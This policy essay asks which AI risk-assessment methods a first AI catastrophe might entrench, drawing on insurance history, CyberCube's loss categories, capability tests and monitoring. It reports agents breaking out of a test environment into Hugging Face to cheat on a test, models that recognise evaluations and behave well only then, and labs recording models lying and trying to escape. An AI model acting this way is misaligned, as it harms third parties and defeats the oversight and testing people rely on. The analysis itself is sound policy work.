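Role-playing exercises can supply some evidence about AI risk. Carpenter and colleagues describe one from 2024, in which RAND, a research institute, asked teams to plan a biological attack as if they were terrorists. Access to a language model made little difference to how workable their plans were. But the exercise tested the models of that time, so it provides little evidence about those of 2026.

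### What insurers use

CyberCube, a firm that sells cyber-risk analysis to insurers, already has a catalogue of simulated cyber catastrophes. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, three of its employees, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sort AI losses into six "event families". They argue that AI needs its own scheme because it can cause harm while working as designed, with no attacker involved.

| Event family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
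|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design breaks a law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a bad decision itself | An Air Canada chatbot's offer of a refund that did not exist |
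| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or manipulate it | The theft of about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup with faked video |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI service that many firms use fails or disappears | The US government's forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 |

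An insurer can check the six families against 11 types of policy and mark each of the 66 combinations as covered, excluded or unclear. If a robot injures a visitor, for instance, the claim might fall under general liability, products liability or neither. The exercise helps an insurer find risks it has accepted without charging for them.

The last family matters most for accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many policies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business uses. An insurer with 1,000 customers that depend on AI might therefore have 270 relying on the same supplier. If a single fault at that supplier cost each of them $2 million, the insurer would face $540 million in claims.

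CyberCube cannot yet calculate such a figure well, because insurers lack the data. An outside scan may show that a company uses Claude, but not whether Claude drafts its emails or approves its payments. Laux and colleagues think insurers will have to monitor their customers' systems from inside, with permission. Their scheme so far lists types of disaster, without probabilities or modelled losses. A catastrophe model would need to simulate individual events within each type.

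*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report published by Trout and colleagues in July 2026, sets out a wider plan to make billions of dollars of insurance cover for AI agents available by 2030. The plan's eight parts include a shared incident database, common standards, clearer contracts and catastrophe models for AI. The report also recommends that regulators or Lloyd's commission disaster scenarios.

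Past claims are an even worse guide to AI risk than they were to hurricane risk. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, if an insurer sets its prices from three years of claims, the average claim is eighteen months old and involves an agent that could handle tasks only about one twenty-third as long as today's agents can. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest using a model's scores on performance tests as a substitute for claims data, which would make those scores affect prices.

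The evidence for the plan is mostly historical. In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products when electricity was new and dangerous, and pooled malpractice claims later helped doctors reduce deaths. These precedents make it plausible that insurers can improve safety, but they do not prove that a test score predicts how much an AI agent will cost its owner.

Several people behind these documents would profit if insurers took up their ideas. CyberCube sells risk analysis. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, and has co-authors at the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Moody's (which now owns RMS), OpenAI and Anthropic. Only Trout endorses everything in the report. Karen Clark had a similar interest in 1992 and still produced the best available estimate of Andrew's losses, but buyers could soon compare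 it with the claims.

Many insurers are beginning to exclude AI losses, which is simpler than estimating them. Laux and colleagues expect insurers to treat AI losses as they treated "silent cyber" between 2018 and 2020, excluding them from ordinary property and liability policies, covering some under cyber policies, and perhaps selling separate AI policies. Trout and colleagues accept some exclusions for now, particularly for losses that start with a failure at a model supplier, because one such failure could affect too many customers at once.

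Exclusions protect insurers without requiring them to calculate the risk, but they leave businesses to bear it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for this kind of AI. For the largest disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure, Trout and colleagues suggest an insurer owned jointly by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. They estimate that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers reacted by withdrawing cover.

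### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The incident was a warning shot, far short of a first major AI catastrophe. According to Forlini, experts told Fortune that investigating it probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was responding to both the incident and a separate finding about Astra, which was not involved in it. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but some of the measures can be matched to one cause or the other.

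Before the incident, OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework with a rule about pausing. It monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run in which models used tools. In response to the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped advanced models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let this work resume case by case, under tighter controls.

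The finding about Astra caused a further change on 7 August, when OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone inside the company used Astra with tools. The remaining measures probably had both causes:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release for two weeks, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold.
- It required stronger barriers between its experiments and the internet, and continuous tests of those barriers.
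- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol.
- Its new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. The system relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, which Forlini points out is not always an accurate account of what the model is trying to do. OpenAI had not yet published its full technical report on the incident, so outsiders could not judge whether the measures would have prevented it.

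Politicians had begun to act before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyberattack abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. Two bills followed on 23 July, but work on both had started earlier.

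| Proposal | Before the disclosure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Its draft is dated 13 July | Its sponsors cited the incident when they announced it |
| FRONTIER Act | Part of a draft bill released on 4 June | A sponsor sought new rules on containing models; a revised version appeared by December |
| Liability for what AI agents do | Existing law already offered some remedies | A Senate hearing in September; liability rules in the SAFE AI Act draft |

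The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order them to do so. The bill covers companies based on their finances and the computation they use (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

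The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, took up one part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that its sponsors had released in June (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The FRONTIER Act would have required risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It still aimed for uniform national standards. By December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

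In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including incident reports and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

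The incident also shifted the debate towards liability. On 29 September an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer access law, in a lawsuit OpenAI calls meritless. The next day Senator Josh Hawley asked at a Senate hearing why AI developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems do. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) covers both events. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, which would give insurers a strong reason to estimate how often such actions happen.

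Other events were also influencing Congress, so the Hugging Face incident did not cause everything that followed it. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the people involved said the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had largely prompted the bill.

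### Compared with 1992

AIR had an estimate for Andrew to compare with the outcome, but nobody seems to have had one for the July incident. Capability thresholds do not appear to have flagged the models involved. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, so it presumably had not classed those models as "Critical". The incident mainly exposed weaknesses in containment and monitoring, and OpenAI changed both.

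| Method | Ready to use? | Estimates a chance or a cost? | Who requires it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training computation | Yes | No | California and the EU, to decide which models their rules cover |
| Capability tests | Yes, though the best models have outgrown some of them | No | California and the EU, through developers' safety frameworks |
| Underwriters' estimates of written scenarios | As a design | Yes, both | No government |
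| CyberCube's event families | As a classification | Not yet | No government |

Scenario tools for insurers are the closest match to the hurricane models of 1992, because a specialist firm offers them to an industry that is not yet convinced it needs them. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents. Lloyd's underwriters were similarly untroubled by Karen Clark's warnings before Hurricane Andrew.

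Tools for assessing AI risk are much less complete than AIR's model was. If a major AI catastrophe happened now, CyberCube's grid would help an insurer see which policies it might have to pay out on. Unlike AIR's program on the morning Andrew struck, it would not estimate the total loss.

Capability tests also resemble the early hurricane models in that they are ready and widely used, but the people who know them best have well-founded doubts about them. No law mentioned hurricane models when Andrew struck, and Florida took three years to set up a procedure for approving them. California and the EU, by contrast, already require developers to publish or keep frameworks that depend on capability tests, and both use training computation to decide which developers the rules cover. The methods already in law do not estimate losses, and nobody has yet finished a method that does.

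## What a first AI catastrophe might make permanent

No major AI catastrophe has happened yet. Earlier disasters and the methods now in use give some idea of what such a catastrophe would leave behind, but not enough to forecast it. There are five questions to ask: which method is ready, which one the disaster seems to prove right, who can require its use, what rule follows, and what that rule leaves out.

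What a first AI catastrophe might make permanent depends on the kind of disaster. A fault in one popular AI model could cost thousands of firms money at once. A group could kill many people with a model's help. AI agents could do large-scale damage that nobody intended. Other kinds are possible, but each of these three would put different people in charge of the response.

### A fault in one popular model

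Suppose a supplier updates its model, and the new version is too willing to approve refunds. Nobody notices for two days, and by then 9,000 firms have paid an average of $400,000 each in refunds they did not owe, $3.6 billion in all. A harmless version of this has already happened. Trout and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then reversed the update a week later because users found it too eager to agree with them.

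Most companies that build on these models keep a backup with another supplier, according to Trout and colleagues. A backup helps when a model stops answering, but much less when the model keeps working and gives wrong answers, because nothing prompts the company to switch.

The method closest to ready is the accumulation model, which cyber insurers already use for failures at large cloud companies. A modelling firm could multiply the number of companies using the faulty AI model by a plausible loss for each. If it announced $3 billion while insurers were still guessing at $500 million, its estimate would play the same role as Karen Clark's fax after Hurricane Andrew. But because the estimate would contain no probability, its success would not show how often suppliers make such mistakes.

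Trout and colleagues want modellers to give each AI scenario a probable maximum loss and a 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss. Reinsurers, Lloyd's or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, could demand such a figure. The plans for AI therefore already include the summary figure that hurricane insurers found hard to replace.

A likely rule would make insurers report what they would lose if their customers' most common AI supplier failed, and hold capital against that loss. Suppose an insurer has 900 customers who would each lose $2 million, and 500 of them use the same supplier. It reports a possible loss of $1 billion. If it changes its mix of customers so that three suppliers have 300 each, the reported loss falls to $600 million. But some attacks, such as hidden instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, could affect every supplier's models.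 Researchers have so far only demonstrated such attacks. A real one could cost the insurer $1.8 billion under either mix, a loss the rule would not require it to report.

Insurers need such a figure only if they bear the losses. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study in which two RAND researchers read the policy documents that US insurers file with regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses, but most have not taken a position. The researchers identified the silent group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. The insurer Allianz Commercial has warned that confirmed AI claims understate the exposure, because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

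A large AI fault would surprise many insurers, as NotPetya did. After NotPetya, Lloyd's required insurers to word their policies more clearly but did not require them to calculate the risk. Insurers could respond to an AI fault the same way, since they already limit AI risk by excluding failures at model suppliers and capping cover at tens of millions of dollars.

### AI help in a mass-casualty attack

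Suppose a small group releases a pathogen, several hundred people die, and investigators find that an AI model helped with the planning. Officials could turn to capability tests, which laws and codes already rely on. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, which would require safety frameworks much like those under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025, and Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make capability thresholds compulsory too.

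If the developer's tests had flagged the model, officials could conclude that the tests worked and the safeguards failed. But the flag would be weak evidence for the tests, because they already flag many of the strongest models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that in spring 2025 OpenAI expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold for biology soon, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If tests flag nine in ten leading models, even a worthless test would have had a 90% chance of flagging the attackers' model. A perfect test would have been certain to flag it, so the flag would favour the perfect test by only 10 to 9.

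If the model had passed its tests, officials would probably blame the developer and give the testing to an independent body. They would probably keep the same tests because no better ones would be ready, just as no better method was ready to replace Rasmussen's after Three Mile Island.

Governments would lead the response, and insurers would play little part. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warns in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Events would follow much the same order as after Piper Alpha, when the British government wrote new regulations within four years and companies then complied.

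The obvious rule would bar developers from releasing a model until an approved evaluator found that it could not give serious help with a biological weapon. Suppose an attack has five difficult steps, and the test flags only models that can help with all five. One model that helps with three steps and another that helps with the other two would both pass, and an attacker could use both. A test also lasts a limited time, so it may miss what people would discover later. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the teams in RAND's role-playing exercise, who gained little from a language model, would later have found a deadlier plan or another use for the model. The rule would also do little about harm that no attacker intends.

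### Agents that do damage on their own

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show what this might look like. Laux and colleagues describe how, in July, the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat on a test. OpenAI had given it the test in an environment without internet access, but the agent found previously unknown software flaws that let it reach other OpenAI computers, one of which was online. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton 2026) reports that in June an AI helping an intruder at an Australian energy utility knocked a firewall offline. The intruder wanted access, and nobody had told the AI to cause an outage.

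In a catastrophic version, agents that maintain hospital or power networks might disable safety systems that were blocking their work, and dozens of people might die before engineers regained control. The easiest responses to adopt would be those that followed the July incident: stronger barriers, constant monitoring and a reliable way to shut agents down. The EU code already gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

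These measures control agents without estimating how dangerous the agents are. A regulator could check that a company has a monitor without asking anyone for a probability. If the regulator wanted a number, the easiest to get would be the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitor catches. A monitor could catch 95 of 100 planted cases and still miss most real ones, because the agents might misbehave in ways the testers had not thought of.

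Monitoring each agent separately would also miss harm that agents cause together. Suppose a rule stops any agent that moves more than $1 million in an hour. If 5,000 agents react to the same news by each moving $900,000 within an hour, they move $4.5 billion in total and the rule stops none of them. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time, so a method for assessing them is unlikely to be ready soon.

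Officials might also disagree about whether a disaster was an attack or an accident. Laux and colleagues point out that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts. At the Australian utility, a criminal caused the intrusion but not the outage. If dozens had died, officials who called it an attack would probably have turned to capability tests, and those who called it an accident to better monitoring. The label they chose in the first week could have influenced the rules for decades.

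### When the next disaster is different

Rules made after a disaster tend to fit that disaster, which is partly sensible because the disaster is evidence about what is likely. Suppose the three kinds of catastrophe above are the only ones, and a regulator has no idea how common each is. If it gives equal weight to every possible mix, then after one AI-assisted attack it should put the chance that the next catastrophe is also an attack at 50%. (The general formula is the number of past events of that kind plus one, divided by the number of all past events plus three.) The other two kinds get 25% each, so a rule aimed only at attacks would leave half the danger unaddressed.

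Such a rule can still do good. If each kind has a 1% chance a year and the rule prevents 80% of attacks, the total chance of a catastrophe falls from about 3% to 2.2%. But people may relax about the other two kinds. A developer might move its safety staff to the tests that decide whether it can sell a model, or customers might take a pass in biology as a sign that an agent is safe to connect to their payment systems. If the other two kinds each become 40% more likely as a result, the benefit disappears, and any larger increase makes a catastrophe more likely than it was before the rule.

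Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for AI, and 40% is a lot. But rules reflect their writers' worries. China's 2025 technical standard for AI services covers 31 categories of risk, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules are aimed mainly at harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Before Three Mile Island, reactor designers had prepared for large pipe breaks, but the accident involved a small leak.

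The gap could be wider with AI than with storms. A rule written after one hurricane at least applies to the next one, but a general-purpose model can fail in all three ways, so its next failure may be of a kind the rule doesn't cover.

### How storms and AI differ

Climate change alters storm rates over decades, and nothing a modeller publishes changes the weather, but AI systems change within months. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) says that insurers did not collectively recognise the effects of the 2019 ransomware attacks until early 2020. Their loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, had risen by 30 points on average. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, a customer's agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start.

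There is also almost no record of losses from AI, whereas Clark began with 113 hurricanes. By July 2026 there had been no major AI-driven cyber incident, according to the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor. At the usual 95% confidence level, three years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above 63%. Smaller losses have occurred, but they are hard to count because insurers record them under other names. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems that let researchers count the harms of drugs.

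AI developers often test the products they sell, whereas AIR modeled a hazard it did not create. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low risk estimate, even if its staff are honest. Insurers would not necessarily correct this bias. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

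Models can often recognise when they are being tested, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so tests may understate the harm a model could do after release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.2% of tests. If the developer retrains the model until that rate halves, the model may behave better, or it may only have learned to recognise 95% of tests.

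In the second case, using the test has made its results a worse guide to the model's behaviour. This resembles counterperformativity. The closest parallel is the banks that gamed the rating agencies' software, though here it can happen without anyone intending it. If a model recognises tests but nobody trains it on the results, the test is inaccurate, but not because it was used.

The worst AI catastrophes would leave nobody to learn from them. Insurers could correct their damage estimates after the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons because most of them were still in business. Some experts think advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and Trout and colleagues point out that no institution can insure against that. A method that needs several catastrophes to improve is a poor choice if one of them might cause extinction.

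Most of these differences suggest that a method adopted after an AI catastrophe would be less accurate than the hurricane models were, but they do not make adoption less likely. Florida approved hurricane models even though there was too little data to test their storm frequencies.

### Why lock-in might be harmless, or not happen

Even a flawed shared method may be better than none. Trout and colleagues credit nuclear insurers with rating accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s, with very little data. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, so their success is better evidence for inspection than for any formula.

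The alternative to a flawed method may be no insurance. The attacks of September 2001 cost the US economy about $150 billion in today's money, including about $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the total to fear, and think that insurers' sudden withdrawal made things worse. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that a similar withdrawal from AI has already begun in the United States. Even a rough model could be valuable if it kept insurers in the market after an AI catastrophe. That is a strong reason to adopt a method quickly, but it does little to justify making the method hard to replace.

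The overall form of a risk method can outlast its versions, even in a field that changes as fast as AI. Individual tests probably won't last, since developers already have to replace them as models outgrow them. But vendors have rewritten their hurricane models many times since 1992, and the 1-in-100-year loss is still in use. A small example in AI is the 10²⁶ threshold, which remains in California law although the executive order that used it was revoked.

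Modellers can also allow for sudden change in their estimates. CyberCube's model gives a 25% chance that insurers' loss ratio will end the year 10 points above plan, and a 10% chance that it will end 20 points above. These odds rest partly on judgment, but an insurer that uses them will at least hold some money in case its estimates are wrong.

A disaster may also produce no lasting response. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself across the internet far faster than he had intended. Bommasani and colleagues recount that it compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Newspapers covered it widely, and a court convicted Morris under a computer crime law. Researchers had warned about the underlying weaknesses for years, but policymakers responded to the incident without fixing them. Once the internet became a commercial network, so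 many people depended on its design that it was hard to change.

So the flaws the worm exposed became locked in, but it did not establish a lasting method of assessing risk. Nobody seems to have had the power reinsurers had in Florida to withhold something every user needed until that user showed its risk was acceptable. The insurance market could respond to AI in the same way. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports an expectation that existing types of policy will absorb the first few large AI losses.

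### How likely lock-in looks

A reasonable, testable definition of lock-in is that regulators or most insurers require a particular method of assessing AI risk within six years of the catastrophe, and that the method then proves hard to replace. On a generous reading, two of the four disasters compared with Andrew led to lock-in, though nuclear regulators took longer than six years. A 50% chance of lock-in after a first AI catastrophe is therefore a fair starting estimate, and may be a little high.

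| First catastrophe | Rough chance of lock-in | What would probably last |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in one popular model | One in three | Exclusions, or a modelled loss from the failure of one supplier |
| AI-assisted attack | Two in three | Tests of dangerous abilities before release |
| Damage by agents | One in four | Duties to monitor agents and shut them down |

These are judgments, and any of them could easily be twenty percentage points out.

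The AI-assisted attack ranks highest because it needs the fewest new steps. Several governments have already written capability tests into laws or codes, and they could make them a condition of release without waiting for insurers. The chance would be lower if the attackers had used a model that anyone can download, because regulators cannot recall such a model and might decide to control laboratory supplies instead.

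If the first catastrophe comes from a fault in one AI model, whether it locks in a risk method depends mostly on who pays. If insurers have excluded these losses by then, they will have little use for a way to estimate them. If a few reinsurers face billions of dollars in claims from policies that never mentioned AI, they will have the same reason to demand a loss estimate as reinsurers had in Florida in 1992. The chance of lock-in would then be closer to one in two.

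Damage by AI agents would probably lead to new rules fastest, since draft laws on shutting systems down already exist. But most of those rules would control agents without measuring their risk, and engineers could improve a monitor without affecting anyone's prices or capital. If insurers or regulators began to rely on one score for how well companies contain their agents, however, companies would have money at stake and the score would become much harder to replace.

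## How to prepare before a first AI catastrophe

Some AI policy specialists are drafting rules for governments to adopt after a disaster. Others think it is a mistake to plan around one, because it may never come, people may explain it away, or it may leave AI developers racing as fast as before.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue for planning around a crisis. They see little hope of a binding international agreement in normal times, because the United States does not want to limit its own industry by treaty and China will not give outsiders access to its models. A crisis could briefly make cooperating a better option than doing nothing.

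One study of the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic identifies four conditions for lasting change. People must see the event as a shared threat, someone must have accepted authority to act, a legal or diplomatic route must already exist, and the main players must gain from keeping the new rules. After the financial crisis, governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on tougher capital rules for banks. During the pandemic, countries argued over where the virus came from, and the response fragmented.

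Nuclear accidents allow a closer comparison. The damage from Three Mile Island stayed inside the United States, and the accident led to no new treaty. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in 1986, and within five months governments had agreed on two conventions, on early warning and mutual help. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had members on both sides of the Cold War and staff who could draft a treaty. Yet after Fukushima in 2011, which received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Having an institution ready helps, but a severe accident may still not produce a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues picked crises that had produced some response, so their cases are better evidence of what helps than of how often crises lead to rules.

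### Why a warning may change nothing

*Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025) is a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence research. It lists cases of AI models lying, cheating and trying to escape in laboratory tests, to which hardly anyone had reacted. COVID-19 had not ended research that makes viruses more dangerous either, although scientists still debate whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic. A disaster could even speed up AI development. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

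The response to the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 was stronger. OpenAI paused some of its training, and members of Congress proposed bills, though Congress had passed none of them by early December.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht expects people to learn too late that AI was involved in a disaster. After a large cyberattack, the public would see failed computers and power cuts long before anyone worked out how the attackers had become so capable. Officials would then tighten the security of power companies and leave AI models alone. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models within days of the disclosure, but it had been running those models itself. If an attacker ran a downloaded model on private computers, no developer would have records to check.

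A third doubt concerns the race to deploy AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals, such as the United States and China, competing to deploy AI that can do any mental work people can. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the AI escapes control, both suffer equally. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 60% chance that the AI works as intended and a 40% chance that each side loses 200. Deploying first is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10, or −30, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.4 × 200, or −80. If a warning shot convinces both sides that each would lose 400 in a disaster, these values fall to −110 and −160, so each side still does better by deploying first.

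| | Disaster costs each side 200 | Disaster costs each side 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −110 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −80 | −160 |
| Advantage of going first | 50 | 50 |

After a warning shot, the outcomes of going first and going second both get worse, but the advantage of going first stays the same because each side faces the disaster either way. If each side also thinks its rival is more careless and has only a 50% chance of success, that advantage rises from 70 to 90. A warning shot could therefore speed up the race.

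Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy regardless of what the other side does. If both sides wait, each gets zero, which is better than −30, and the warning makes waiting more attractive still. Tan acknowledges a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable once the expected harm exceeds the benefit of going first. That model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether each side can trust the other to stop. OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, but the pause set it back far less than losing the race would.

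Tan thinks a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require a bond from whoever deploys first, and keep it if the system is unsafe. They could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In Tan's example, the advantage of going first disappears once the loser gets about 42% of the prize.

None of the sceptics recommends waiting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends that governments build the legal and technical means to halt AI development before they have the political will to use them. That suggests judging any preparation by whether it would be worth having if no disaster ever came. The failures in the insurance history point to six measures that should pass this test.

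### Several methods, one of them public

Insurers came to rely on a few vendors whose models shared one storm record. In Heinrich and colleagues' simulation, using several risk models made mass insurer failures rarer, but only because each model had a different weak spot. Having two laboratories run similar capability tests on the same AI model would not give that protection, because both would be wrong if the model recognised the tests and behaved well during them.

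A better second method would use a different kind of evidence. One candidate is STPA, a hazard analysis method that engineers use for complex systems. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what, from regulators and company executives down to the AI model. They ask how each control could be wrong, late or missing, and write out the scenarios in which that causes a loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that companies share these scenarios with governments, which could use them in response plans and exercises. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, but a model can't skew its results by behaving well in a test.

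At least one method for assessing AI risk should be open to inspection, like the hurricane model that university researchers built for Florida. A government safety institute could build one now. Publishing all of it would create a problem that Florida did not face, because developers can train AI systems on published test questions. The institute could instead publish its procedure and scoring rules and keep the questions secret.

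Hiring is a bigger obstacle than money, since agencies cannot match the technical staff of the largest cloud companies. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years when announcing it in 2023, and that the European Union allocated €1 billion to carry out its AI Act. They put the cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

### Estimates on record before the event

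Hurricane Andrew tested AIR's damage estimate but hardly tested its storm frequencies, yet buyers accepted both. Governments could guard against the same mistake with AI by asking forecasters to publish a likelihood and a cost for each scenario before a disaster happens.

Suppose two teams estimate the risk of a serious fault at a major AI supplier. Team A publishes a 5% yearly chance and a cost of $30 billion. Team B publishes 0.5% and $4 billion. The fault happens the next year and costs $4.5 billion. Newspapers would praise Team B, and regulators might adopt its whole method. But Team A had given the fault ten times the probability, so Team B's low probability deserves less trust than before. Because both teams published a probability as well as a cost, a regulator could keep Team B's way of estimating damage and check its probabilities more closely.

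One event is still little evidence of how often such events happen, so the teams should also forecast smaller incidents, which happen often enough to test the forecasts. If Team A expects 20 incidents a year costing over $10 million and Team B expects five, a year with 18 would almost rule out Team B's figure.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue against basing plans on how likely each risk is. Experts' AI forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, and Britain's national risk assessment leaves out risks more than two years away or with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. That is a good reason not to base a plan on any single estimate, but a weaker reason not to publish estimates, because people can later show an estimate was wrong only if it was published.

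Insurers and risk agencies could start preparing now, and the main drawbacks would be the experts' time it takes and some embarrassment. Carpenter and colleagues have designed a procedure, and Trout and colleagues want regulators or Lloyd's to commission the scenarios. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and agencies would file dated plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Insurers and risk agencies could file their estimates there too.

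### Reviewers with access and the power to refuse

Florida's reviewers see a hurricane model's trade secrets and can reject the model. Outside evaluators of AI usually have no such power, and Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's published findings.

Chatham House proposes giving government safety institutes formal authority in a crisis, since the institutes already have testing agreements with the leading developers. Mengesha proposes an independent panel with rotating members to choose scenarios and set the rules for audits, so companies have less chance to win over the reviewers. In the United States, Congress could create a regulator by passing any of the three leading bills. Developers could act sooner by signing contracts that let reviewers publish their conclusions and describe, in general terms, what the company redacted.

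Florida's experience suggests that such a body can be small, but it needs steady funding and full membership. The commission's vacant seats included those of the meteorologist and the statistician, the experts best placed to question estimates of storm frequency. Some members should come from outside the profession that built the method, or the body may review only one kind of method, as Florida's has.

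### Rules that name a purpose and expire

Britain could drop its duty to quantify offshore risks in 2005 because the broader duty to show that a platform was safe did not depend on it. The US capital formula for insurers specifies the 1-in-100-year loss, so changing the measure means changing the rule. An AI law could require developers to show that their models give no serious help with a biological weapon, and let regulators keep a list of accepted tests that they can revise. A law that specifies a test or an amount of training computation is easier to enforce but harder to change.

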